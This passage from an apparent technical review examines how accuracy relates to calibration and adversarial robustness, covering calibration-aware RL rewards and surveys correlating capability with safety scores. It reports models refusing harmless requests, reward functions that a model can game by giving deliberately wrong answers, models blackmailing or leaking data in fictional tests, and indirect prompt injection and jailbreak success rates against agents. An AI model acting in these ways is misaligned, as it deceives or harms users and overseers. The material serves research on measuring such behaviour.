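The gap between mean confidence and the accuracy before the training step widens for the overconfident model and narrows for the underconfident one, in line with the proof. The opposite happens when the gap is measured against the accuracy after the step. This holds in general when the loss is the squared gap, because Cov(R, φ) cannot exceed Var(R) when confidence lies between 0 and 1. A step that raises accuracy therefore raises mean confidence by no more than it raises accuracy. This may be why ECE often falls during RLVR.

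The proof also keeps the confidence attached to each answer fixed, so the model can become less confident only by changing which answers it gives. In the overconfident example, giving the two answers equally often would lower mean confidence by only 0.01 but accuracy by 10 points. If the model instead stated 0.6 after both answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy would disappear and accuracy would stay at 60%. Changing the stated confidence without changing the answers can therefore avoid the conflict.

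### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, asks the model to state a confidence q with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = R − (q − R)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right, so calibration does not reduce accuracy at the optimum.

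The table lists accuracy first, then the ECE of stated confidence. The rows for medical diagnosis and code come from Puri and colleagues, who used Qwen3-8B. The other rows come from Damani and colleagues.

| Test | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Six other collections, after training on HotpotQA | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Maths | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
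| Five other collections, after training on maths | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |
| Medical diagnosis | 50%, 0.34 | 55%, 0.02 |
| Code | 29%, 0.56 | 27%, 0.53 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on all tasks except code, where it barely helped. Accuracy changed by less than one point on HotpotQA and maths, and rose or fell by up to five points on the other tasks.

Weighting the Brier penalty too heavily can reward deliberately wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies which rewards encourage both accuracy and calibration. If the reward consists only of the Brier penalty, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus twice the Brier penalty, the highest expected reward for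 an answer with probability p of being correct is 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below one half, so on hard questions the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores zero.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on each reward. The HotpotQA questions in their test lack some of their source paragraphs, and the HotpotQA column gives accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions. DeepMath is a collection of difficult maths problems.

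| Reward | Expected reward at the best confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | DeepMath accuracy, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier penalty only | −p(1 − p) | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | p² | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 2p² − p | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions than on easy ones, as the formula predicts. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, another maths dataset, so a bad incentive doesn't always change what a model learns.

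A reward with the right optimum isn't always enough either. Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards that all favour accuracy and honest confidence at the optimum but differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Models trained with a lower relative penalty on overconfidence were generally more overconfident. But training with the highest relative penalty reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath questions to 33.1%, about 20 points lower than training with the correctness-only reward. The reward's optimum does not require this loss, so the cause must lie in the training process.

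Another obstacle is that a reward can reinforce a confidence level only after the model has stated it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 0.5. If a model states 0.2 only once in a hundred answers, training can make it more likely to state 0.2 only very slowly, even when 0.2 is the best choice.

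In an RLCR run, expected calibration error (ECE) fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model's confidence mostly shifted between a few high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. To address this, CalibSFT first trains the model on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved both ECE and AUROC for five methods and kept accuracy about the same.

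### Training the answer and the confidence separately

DCPO, the method of Ma and colleagues, splits each response into a part with the reasoning and answer and a part with the stated confidence. The first part receives a reward for correctness. The second receives a reward for closeness to the midpoint between the correctness of that answer and the accuracy of the whole group of responses. Each reward adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in its own part, although the same network produces both parts.

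On the five maths benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, on par with GRPO's 60.4%, and an ECE of 0.128. Ma and colleagues compare this ECE with the untrained model's 0.435, a reduction of 71%. Much of the improvement remains when DCPO is compared with GRPO, whose ECE was 0.372 with stated confidence and 0.248 with token probabilities. On code, DCPO lowered ECE from 0.287 to 0.175 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

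In the reported results, RLCR also loses accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on the baseline. RLCR's accuracy was 56.5%, 3.9 points below GRPO. When the GRPO model also had to state its confidence, its accuracy fell to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. On AIME24, RLCR was 7.2 points below GRPO even when GRPO stated its confidence, but this is a difference of only about two of the 30 questions.

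Fan and colleagues later trained the same model with the same methods, three times each, and got different results. Both studies used the model's stated confidence. The table gives accuracy, then ECE, on maths.

| Training | Ma and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4%, 0.435 | 43.9%, 0.472 |
| GRPO | 57.4%, 0.372 | 70.6%, 0.199 |
| RLCR | 56.5%, 0.139 | 68.2%, 0.159 |
| DCPO | 60.8%, 0.128 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

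In both studies, RLCR had a lower ECE than GRPO and slightly lower accuracy. DCPO had the lowest ECE in one study and the highest of the three trained models in the other, though there its difference from GRPO was within the variation between runs. Fan and colleagues allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 3,000, included two more test sets, and asked the model to discuss possible errors before stating its confidence. Any of these differences could affect the results, and neither study tested them separately.

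DCPO's confidence reward may itself encourage overconfidence. Tan and colleagues point out that it is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which stating the true probability earns the best expected score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target confidence is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Because the reward depends on the absolute distance from the target, the model does best by stating the more common target, 0.85, instead of its true accuracy, 0.70.

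Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, reserves one token for high confidence and another for low confidence, and uses their relative probability as the model's confidence instead of asking the model to write a number. Training can then adjust this value directly, without needing the model to sample different numbers. CREDO also puts more weight on answers whose outcome differs most from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

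In one set of matched runs on maths, accuracy was 75.3% with CREDO and 71.7% with GRPO, and expected calibration error was 0.094 and 0.174 respectively. CREDO's accuracy fell to 72.1% without the extra weight on surprising outcomes. A calibration signal can therefore also improve accuracy.

Two reports from October 2026 are also encouraging. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) reports improvements in both task performance and calibration, including for a multi-step agent. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR's reward and aims, more modestly, to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

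### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

A developer who samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest confidence mainly needs correct answers to rank above wrong ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues measured this ranking among answers to the same question in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026). They measured confidence by the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. This average does not estimate the chance that the answer is right, so they did not calculate ECE.

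During GRPO training, accuracy rose but the model got worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. To explain this, Wang and colleagues rewrote GRPO's training step as a comparison between pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. GRPO pushes the two log-probabilities apart with the same force for every pair, even if the correct answer is already far ahead. It can therefore keep widening gaps that are already large while other pairs stay in the wrong order.

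Their method, CAPO, uses a force that shrinks as the correct answer's lead, t, grows:

force ∝ 1 / (1 + e^(t/τ))

The constant τ sets how quickly the right-hand side shrinks as the correct answer moves ahead. With τ = 0.5, the value used for the larger model, the right-hand side is 0.88 when the correct answer trails by 1 and 0.12 when it leads by 1, so CAPO concentrates on pairs in the wrong order.

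On AIME 2025, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a ranking score of 0.63 with GRPO and 0.78 with CAPO. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.54 with GRPO and 0.79 with CAPO. Accuracy was about the same under both methods. When the larger model's confidence was used to help choose among several sampled answers to the 2024 and 2025 questions, accuracy was 33.3% with GRPO and 38.3% with CAPO.

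This change alone did not preserve accuracy. CAPO also has to ignore correct training answers to which the original model gave a low probability and wrong ones to which it gave a very high probability. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early or fell.

### A property of the model or of the objective

The trade-off is not inherent to the model, since several changes in training have improved calibration while keeping accuracy about the same. One of them hardly affected the model's answers. Fan and colleagues trained a model with GRPO for correctness alone and added a separate output that learned to predict whether each answer was right. Accuracy was 70.2% and ECE was 0.106, compared with 71.7% and 0.174 for GRPO with stated confidence. The model evidently contained useful information about its own errors, but the GRPO reward did not encourage reporting it.

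Ma and colleagues concluded the opposite from a similar test. They added a confidence predictor to their GRPO model, and its ECE of 0.271 was no better than the 0.248 from token probabilities. They suggest that RLVR distorts the model's internal representation. But their predictor used only the probabilities of the leading tokens at each point in the answer. Damani and colleagues used a second language model that took the question and the answer as input, and it lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.07. On other datasets its ECE was 0.24, so such a predictor may not work well on unfamiliar questions.

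Most of the overconfidence in stated confidence therefore seems to come from the training objective. A model trained with GRPO is usually not on the Pareto frontier between accuracy and calibration, because another training method can improve its calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. RLCR sometimes loses accuracy, possibly because training is noisy or the network is too small to learn both tasks well. The optimum of RLCR's reward cannot explain this loss, because calibration does not reduce accuracy there.

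The conflict is harder to avoid with token probabilities. In the earlier example of two possible answers, a model with calibrated probabilities of 60% and 40% is right only 52% of the time when it samples an answer according to those probabilities. A developer can raise accuracy to 60% by always taking the more probable answer. When the model reasons at length before answering, finding that answer usually requires more computation, because the developer has to sample many responses and take a vote.

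The training objective also affects the correlation across models. Fan and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on maths, once with each method. The table gives accuracy first, then the ECE of the models' stated confidence.

| Parameters | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 46.0%, 0.391 | 49.4%, 0.145 | 50.1%, 0.203 |
| 4 billion | 66.0%, 0.221 | 66.3%, 0.186 | 65.1%, 0.220 |
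| 8 billion | 71.7%, 0.174 | 68.2%, 0.167 | 71.5%, 0.222 |

Under GRPO, the larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. Under RLCR and DCPO, the larger models were more accurate, but the smallest model had the lowest ECE. GRPO probably differs because it leaves confidence high at every size. If the GRPO models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence was the sum of accuracy and ECE, or about 0.85, 0.88 and 0.89 from smallest to largest. Accuracy rose by 26 points across these models and confidence by only 4, so ECE fell mainly because the larger models got more answers right.

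## Surveys that correlate properties across many models

Fan and colleagues knew what differed between the three sizes of Qwen3 they compared. Researchers who run surveys give up some of that control to cover more models. They take dozens of finished models, usually from several developers, score each one on several properties and calculate how strongly the properties correlate. The sign of a correlation depends partly on which models they include, as the nine invented classifiers illustrated, and partly on how they measure each property. Accuracy correlates strongly and positively with some measures of robustness and calibration, hardly at all with others, and negatively with a few.

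### A single score for capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. If a benchmark does, a developer can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, the practice named in the title. The language models in the study date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones, so its figures are out of date, but later surveys use similar methods.

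Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because its scores were more spread out. They then calculated the *first principal component*. This is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, when the squares of the weights must add up to 1:

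capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The capability scores ranged from −7.56, for a model with half a billion parameters, to +4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, one of the largest models.

This one number, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 scores because the average correlation between any two tests was high, at 0.675. If every pair had exactly this correlation, the component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12 of the variance, or 70%.

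The last step is a Spearman correlation between capability and each safety test, which takes account only of the order of the models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 4 / 120 = 0.8

A safety test whose correlation with capability is near 0.675 is about as closely tied to capability as the capability tests are to one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, and found high correlations for about half of the safety tests. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability.

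### Fixed test questions and fresh attacks

The correlation between robustness and capability was positive or negative depending on the kind of test. The table shows how scores on each test correlated with capability, or with ImageNet accuracy for the image tests. On every test, a higher score means the model is more robust. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a language model break its safety rules.

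| Test | Type of model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: photographs that classifiers find hard | Image | +0.979 |
| ANLI: questions written to fool early language models | Language | +0.815 |
| AdvGLUE: altered versions of ordinary test questions | Language | +0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++: alterations aimed at more recent models | Language | +0.458 |
| GCG jailbreaks | Language | −0.284 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Language | −0.314 |
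| TAP jailbreaks | Language | −0.428 |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet, 8/255 | Image | −0.418 |

Every test with a positive correlation uses a fixed set of inputs that people collected or altered with earlier models in mind. For newer models, these inputs are mostly hard questions. AdvGLUE, for example, consists of questions from an ordinary test called GLUE, with changes such as typos and paraphrases. Scores on the unaltered questions had a correlation of 0.617 with capability, so the alterations hardly changed what the test measured. ImageNet-A contains no altered images, so accuracy on it is not robust accuracy in the sense used here.

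In the gradient attack, by contrast, a program computes a new alteration for each image and classifier. More accurate classifiers tended to be less robust to this attack (a correlation of −0.418), but the choice of models could explain that. The appendix lists 63 adversarially trained networks and one ordinary ResNet-50. Only 12 of the 63 are architectures that appear once, and the other 51 are versions of four similar networks, each trained with 9 or 14 different limits on the size of the alteration. The ℓ2 limits range from 0.01, which allows almost no alteration, to 5, and the limits per colour value range from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

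A collection that repeats the same four networks at many budgets mostly shows within-model trade-offs, even though each data point is a finished model. In the Y model's terms, allocation varies much more than acquisition across such a collection.

A fairer comparison would keep the budget fixed. Ten of the networks share an ℓ2 budget of 3 and nine share a budget of 4/255, but Ren and colleagues report only the pooled figure. The result might well be different at a fixed budget, since among the 30 ImageNet networks that Bunzel surveyed at 4/255, the ten most robust had above-average clean accuracy. The ImageNet-A correlation also comes from a separate set of 63 ordinary classifiers, so the difference between +0.979 and −0.418 reflects different models as well as different tests.

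The three negative correlations for jailbreaks are weaker evidence than they look. With 26 models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.39 to differ from zero at the 5% level, and only the TAP correlation is. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the data and reports that the jailbreak rankings correlate clearly with one another, so the three correlations largely repeat one result.

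The jailbreak correlations were far more negative for base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, ranging from −0.615 to −0.792. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the correlation was −0.655 for base models and −0.182 for chat models. A likely reason is that the score counts every failed attack as resistance. A weak base model that responds to a harmful request with nonsense scores the same as a model that refuses, so the most capable base models appear the least safe. Developers have trained chat models to refuse some requests, and differences in that training can affect the scores more than differences in capability do.

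### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

The result for calibration depended almost entirely on the measure. Ren and colleagues used the Brier score and *RMS calibration error*, which resembles ECE but is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. They reversed both measures, so a positive correlation means that more accurate models are better calibrated. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

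| Measure | Chat models on MMLU | Image classifiers on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.985 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.201 | 0.152 |

The two measures differ because the Brier score contains a second term besides calibration. Take all the predictions with confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. Each right prediction contributes (1 − c)² to the score and each wrong one contributes c², so their average is

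a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a − 2ac + c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Averaging over all the confidence levels gives

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

The average of (a − c)² is the calibration term, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The average of a(1 − a) is the *refinement term*, which is small when nearly all the predictions at a given confidence are right. Ren and colleagues computed the Brier score over every answer option instead of only the chosen one, but the same algebra applies to each.

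Two invented models show how the terms can pull apart. Each gives the same confidence to all its answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, but B's Brier score is less than half of A's because B is right more often.

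Squaring also means that moderate miscalibration adds little to the Brier score. If model A's confidence rose to 0.8 while its accuracy stayed at 70%, its score would rise by only 0.01. Losing about 2.7 points of accuracy would raise the score by the same amount, even with perfect calibration. Models in a survey can easily differ in accuracy by tens of points, so the refinement term tends to determine their ranking.

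The refinement term depends on more than accuracy. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models are both correct 80% of the time. One assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer, so its refinement term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The other assigns 1.0 to half its answers, all of which are correct, and 0.6 to the rest. Its refinement term is half of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12. The Brier score therefore also improves when confidence helps separate correct answers from wrong ones.

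Ren and colleagues point out that the Brier score can isolate changes in calibration when accuracy stays the same, as it often does when researchers compare ways of calibrating a single model. The score is a misleading measure of calibration across models of different accuracy, because it also depends on accuracy. The near-perfect correlation between accuracy and the Brier score is therefore mostly a result of how the score is defined.

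The correlation with RMS calibration error is weaker and also less stable. Ren and colleagues write that their results did not change significantly with the dataset or with temperature tuning, which rescales a model's confidence with one adjustable number. That is true of the Brier score, whose correlation with accuracy was at least 0.83 in every case. For RMS calibration error, their appendix gives a wider range:

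| Test | Chat models | Chat models, tuned | Base models | Base models, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.201 | −0.082 | 0.025 | −0.359 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.479 | −0.070 | 0.319 | −0.111 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.386 | 0.310 | 0.412 | 0.124 |

Before tuning, more accurate models were somewhat better calibrated on two of the three tests. Tuning lowered every correlation and made four of the six negative. More accurate models may therefore need less rescaling, but they are not consistently better calibrated afterward. Like ECE, RMS calibration error depends on the choice of bins.

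Most of the chat models in the same study are further-trained versions of its base models, so comparing the two groups is close to a within-model comparison. RMS calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in the chat models, a difference that a survey of chat models alone could not have revealed. This fits OpenAI's report that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated.

### Accurate image classifiers that are easier to fool

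Differences in training budget could explain the negative correlation in the gradient-attack survey, but they cannot explain a negative relation among classifiers that never had adversarial training. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 such classifiers for ImageNet, published between 2012 and 2017. The strongest attacks succeeded almost every time on all of them, so success rates could not distinguish the models. Su and colleagues instead measured how small a change was enough to make each classifier give a particular wrong label. A classifier that withstands larger changes is more robust.

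AlexNet, with a clean accuracy of 56.9%, was the most robust. NASNet was the most accurate, at 82.7%, and the easiest to fool. For the largest change to any single colour value, they fitted the formula

smallest successful change = [2.9 × ln(error) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

where error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. With AlexNet's error of 0.431, the formula gives 0.038. With NASNet's error of 0.173, it gives 0.011, less than a third as much. The trend was similar when Su and colleagues used only the 327 images that all 18 classifiers labelled correctly, so it does not arise because the accurate models faced harder images.

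The formula describes the whole group poorly, though, because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six models on the Pareto frontier. Robustness falls as accuracy rises along any such frontier, by definition, and models away from it follow the trend less closely. A small MobileNet was among the most vulnerable models, although its accuracy of 59.1% was only about two points higher than AlexNet's. Su and colleagues did not report a correlation for all 18 models.

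Architecture affected robustness more than size did, but within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks withstood slightly larger changes per colour value and were generally more accurate. ResNet accuracy, for instance, rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152. Accuracy and robustness tended to rise together within these families, although the most accurate families were among the easiest to fool. This pattern is the reverse of the nine-classifier example. The evidence for the trend within families is weak, because each family has only three to five networks and the robustness gains were slight.

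Su and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers might be easier to fool because they respond to fine details. A network needs this sensitivity to tell similar breeds of dog apart, but it also lets an attacker fool the network with a smaller change.

### Size and resistance to attack

Surveys that relate robustness to size instead of accuracy face a similar difficulty, because large models differ from small ones in other ways. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, which reported that attacks succeed less often against larger image models, illustrates this with training data. Across its 36 models, ten times as many training images went with a fall of 3.2 points in the average success rate of attacks. But the larger models usually had more training data as well, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. When *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial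 Robustness* includes both in one formula, the result is

attack success (%) = 137.67 − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images)

With size held constant, ten times as much data is associated with an improvement of less than half a point, so most of the apparent benefit of data in the simpler analysis came from size. The apparent benefit of size may in turn come from something else, such as better training methods or more carefully chosen images. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates.

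In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared language models of different sizes within the same family. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model to classify text, attacked it, and counted how many of its correct answers became wrong. They excluded answers that were wrong before the attack so that low accuracy on unattacked inputs would not be mistaken for poor robustness.

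The effect of model size on robustness depended on the task. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, larger models were no more robust, although accuracy on unattacked inputs rose with size from about 88% to 96%. In a second family, Qwen2.5, larger models appeared to be more robust on two of four classification tasks.

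The result was much clearer for Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training. Howe and colleagues tested whether attacks could make these models answer harmful questions, and found that resistance rose steadily with size, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They attribute this to the safety training, because larger models learned more from each attacked example in their own adversarial training. If so, size helps mainly by making safety training more effective, and a large model without such training may be no harder to attack than a small one.

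Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size they studied, doubling the compute of both attackers and defenders favored the attackers. This advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually disappear.

### Resistance to misuse across developers

Capability predicts resistance to misuse poorly among deployed models, which come from companies with different approaches to safety training. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability by averaging scores on MMLU and a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was +0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025. Adding newer models, for a total of 41, raised the correlation to +0.34 (95% interval +0.03 to +0.60).

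Wang and colleagues also put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Avoiding these actions correlated negatively with capability, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40, and both intervals included zero. Success at ordinary customer-service tasks correlated with capability at +0.60.

The pooled figures hide large differences between developers. This table gives the correlation of capability with each kind of safety among the models of one company:

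| Developer | Models | Resistance to jailbreaks | Avoidance of blackmail and leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| Qwen | 5 | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

These figures are very uncertain because each group has so few models. Four models would come out in exactly the opposite order by chance one time in 24. The differences between companies are easier to see in the scores. Three models with nearly equal capability, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 for avoiding blackmail and leaking, where 1 is best.

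Wang and colleagues were also misled at first by a small sample. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless records of an agent's actions seemed worse at resisting harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of those 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative, so a correlation across seven models is weak evidence of a trade-off between them.

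Other surveys also find little relation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to take control of AI agents through text in the emails, web pages or code that the agents read. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability and robustness were only weakly correlated across the 13 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the most vulnerable. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, so the models did not all face the same effort, but the organizers hid the models' names to reduce this bias.

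*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

How researchers count successes can also hide a correlation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), based on another large public competition, reports attack success rates near 100% across diverse models, and a test that every model fails cannot be used to rank them. These rates can be consistent with the low rates in the Gray Swan competition, which are per attempt. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

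Changes over time can also produce a positive correlation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests of advanced models. The UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the report found that safeguards are improving. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, testers once needed only minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules and now need longer, though they could still bypass every system's safeguards. Protection also varied between companies. Newer models are also more capable, so a survey that mixes old and new models may find that capability and resistance to attack rise together, even if the resistance comes entirely from separate work on safeguards.

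### Correlations that depend on the measure

Measures other than the Brier score can also make a property look like capability. Wang and colleagues scored the same 20 models in three ways on R-Judge, a test that asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe.

| Way of scoring R-Judge | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| F1, which combines the share of unsafe records found with the share of alarms that are right | +0.76 |
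| Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe and on unsafe records | +0.71 |
| Specificity, the share of safe records judged safe | +0.16 |

A researcher using F1 or balanced accuracy would conclude that more capable models are clearly better judges of safety, but one using specificity would find almost no relation. Another weakness of F1 is that a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

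In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models and 48 benchmarks. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models alike, even when they were meant to measure different things. Sharing this grading method predicted the similarity between two benchmarks better than sharing a subject did. A correlation between two properties may therefore arise partly because researchers graded both the same way.

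Some benchmarks also seem to measure something other than their stated subject. In one meant to detect social bias, models are told that Maria and John go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on this benchmark correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias.

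Desai and colleagues also found negative correlations that do not appear to be measurement artifacts. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. One explanation is that developers differ in how cautious they make their models, which corresponds to differing allocation in the Y model. Scores for privacy and for avoiding unsafe behaviour were also strongly negatively correlated with capability. The main results held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

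Some of the positive correlations in these surveys are more trustworthy than others. More accurate models do perform better on fixed collections of hard inputs, but that performance is mostly another measure of accuracy. Among safety-trained models from one developer, larger ones can be harder to attack, as the Qwen2.5 chat models were, though this doesn't hold for every company. The link between accuracy and the Brier score is largely arithmetic. The link between accuracy and calibration error is weak and can change sign. Across developers, resistance to jailbreaks has no stable relation with capability. Accuracy and resistance to small image alterations are negatively correlated in surveys that mix many training budgets and among the leading ordinary classifiers, but the correlation appears to be positive on leaderboards that test every adversarially trained model at one budget.

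## Studies that observed both levels in the same set of models

A few studies compare the same models at both levels. In some, two good properties rise together across groups of models but trade off within each group. In others, the correlation has the same sign at both levels, or its sign depends on the test images or the measurement method.

### Robust classifiers and their ordinary counterparts

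On all four lists in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench, the ten most robust models have above-average clean accuracy, but robust models as a group have lower clean accuracy than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The table separates the ten most robust models from the rest and counts an ordinary model as a counterpart only if it has exactly the same architecture.

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy, ten most robust | Clean accuracy, the rest | Mean gap to exact counterparts | Range of these gaps |
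|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.65% | 86.79% | −7.92 points (41 models) | −15.76 to −2.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 93.80% | 89.78% | −4.04 points (9 models) | −6.95 to −0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 74.87% | 63.66% | −13.96 points (10 models) | −21.52 to −6.90 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 77.94% | 70.71% | −8.52 points (30 models) | −20.51 to +0.39 |

ImageNet is the only dataset on which any robust model beats its exact counterpart. For 94 models, the only counterpart is a substitute with a related architecture. Excluding these models slightly widens the average gap on both CIFAR-10 lists, so the substitutes did not create the trade-off there.

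On CIFAR-100, leaving them out shrinks the gap, and the smaller figure is more trustworthy because the larger one seems to include a CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below that of its substitute. The substitute's accuracy would then be 95.34%, exactly what Bunzel lists for the same network on CIFAR-10.

Some of the survey's figure captions also contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are more plausible because they agree with the survey's description of the leading model, which has a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

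Bunzel gives no correlation coefficient, so the evidence for a positive relation is the difference between the averages. Part of that difference probably reflects progress over time. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.56%, compared with 77.35% for those published in 2024, and the most robust model on each of the four lists comes from the same 2024 paper.

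The positive relation also depends on leaving the ordinary models out of the correlation. Suppose somebody added an ordinary counterpart for every robust CIFAR-10 model, and each had a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255, like the ordinary network that Tsipras and colleagues tested. Going by the average gap with substitutes included, the robust group would have 7.59 points less clean accuracy and 53.44 points more robust accuracy. With two groups of equal size, this difference would contribute

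¼ × (−7.59) × 53.44 ≈ −101

to the covariance. The covariance among the robust models would count for only half, because they would make up half of the collection. It would have to exceed about 200 to keep the total positive. Even with a perfect correlation, that would take standard deviations of, for example, 10 points in clean accuracy and 20 points in robust accuracy. The pooled correlation would therefore very probably be negative.

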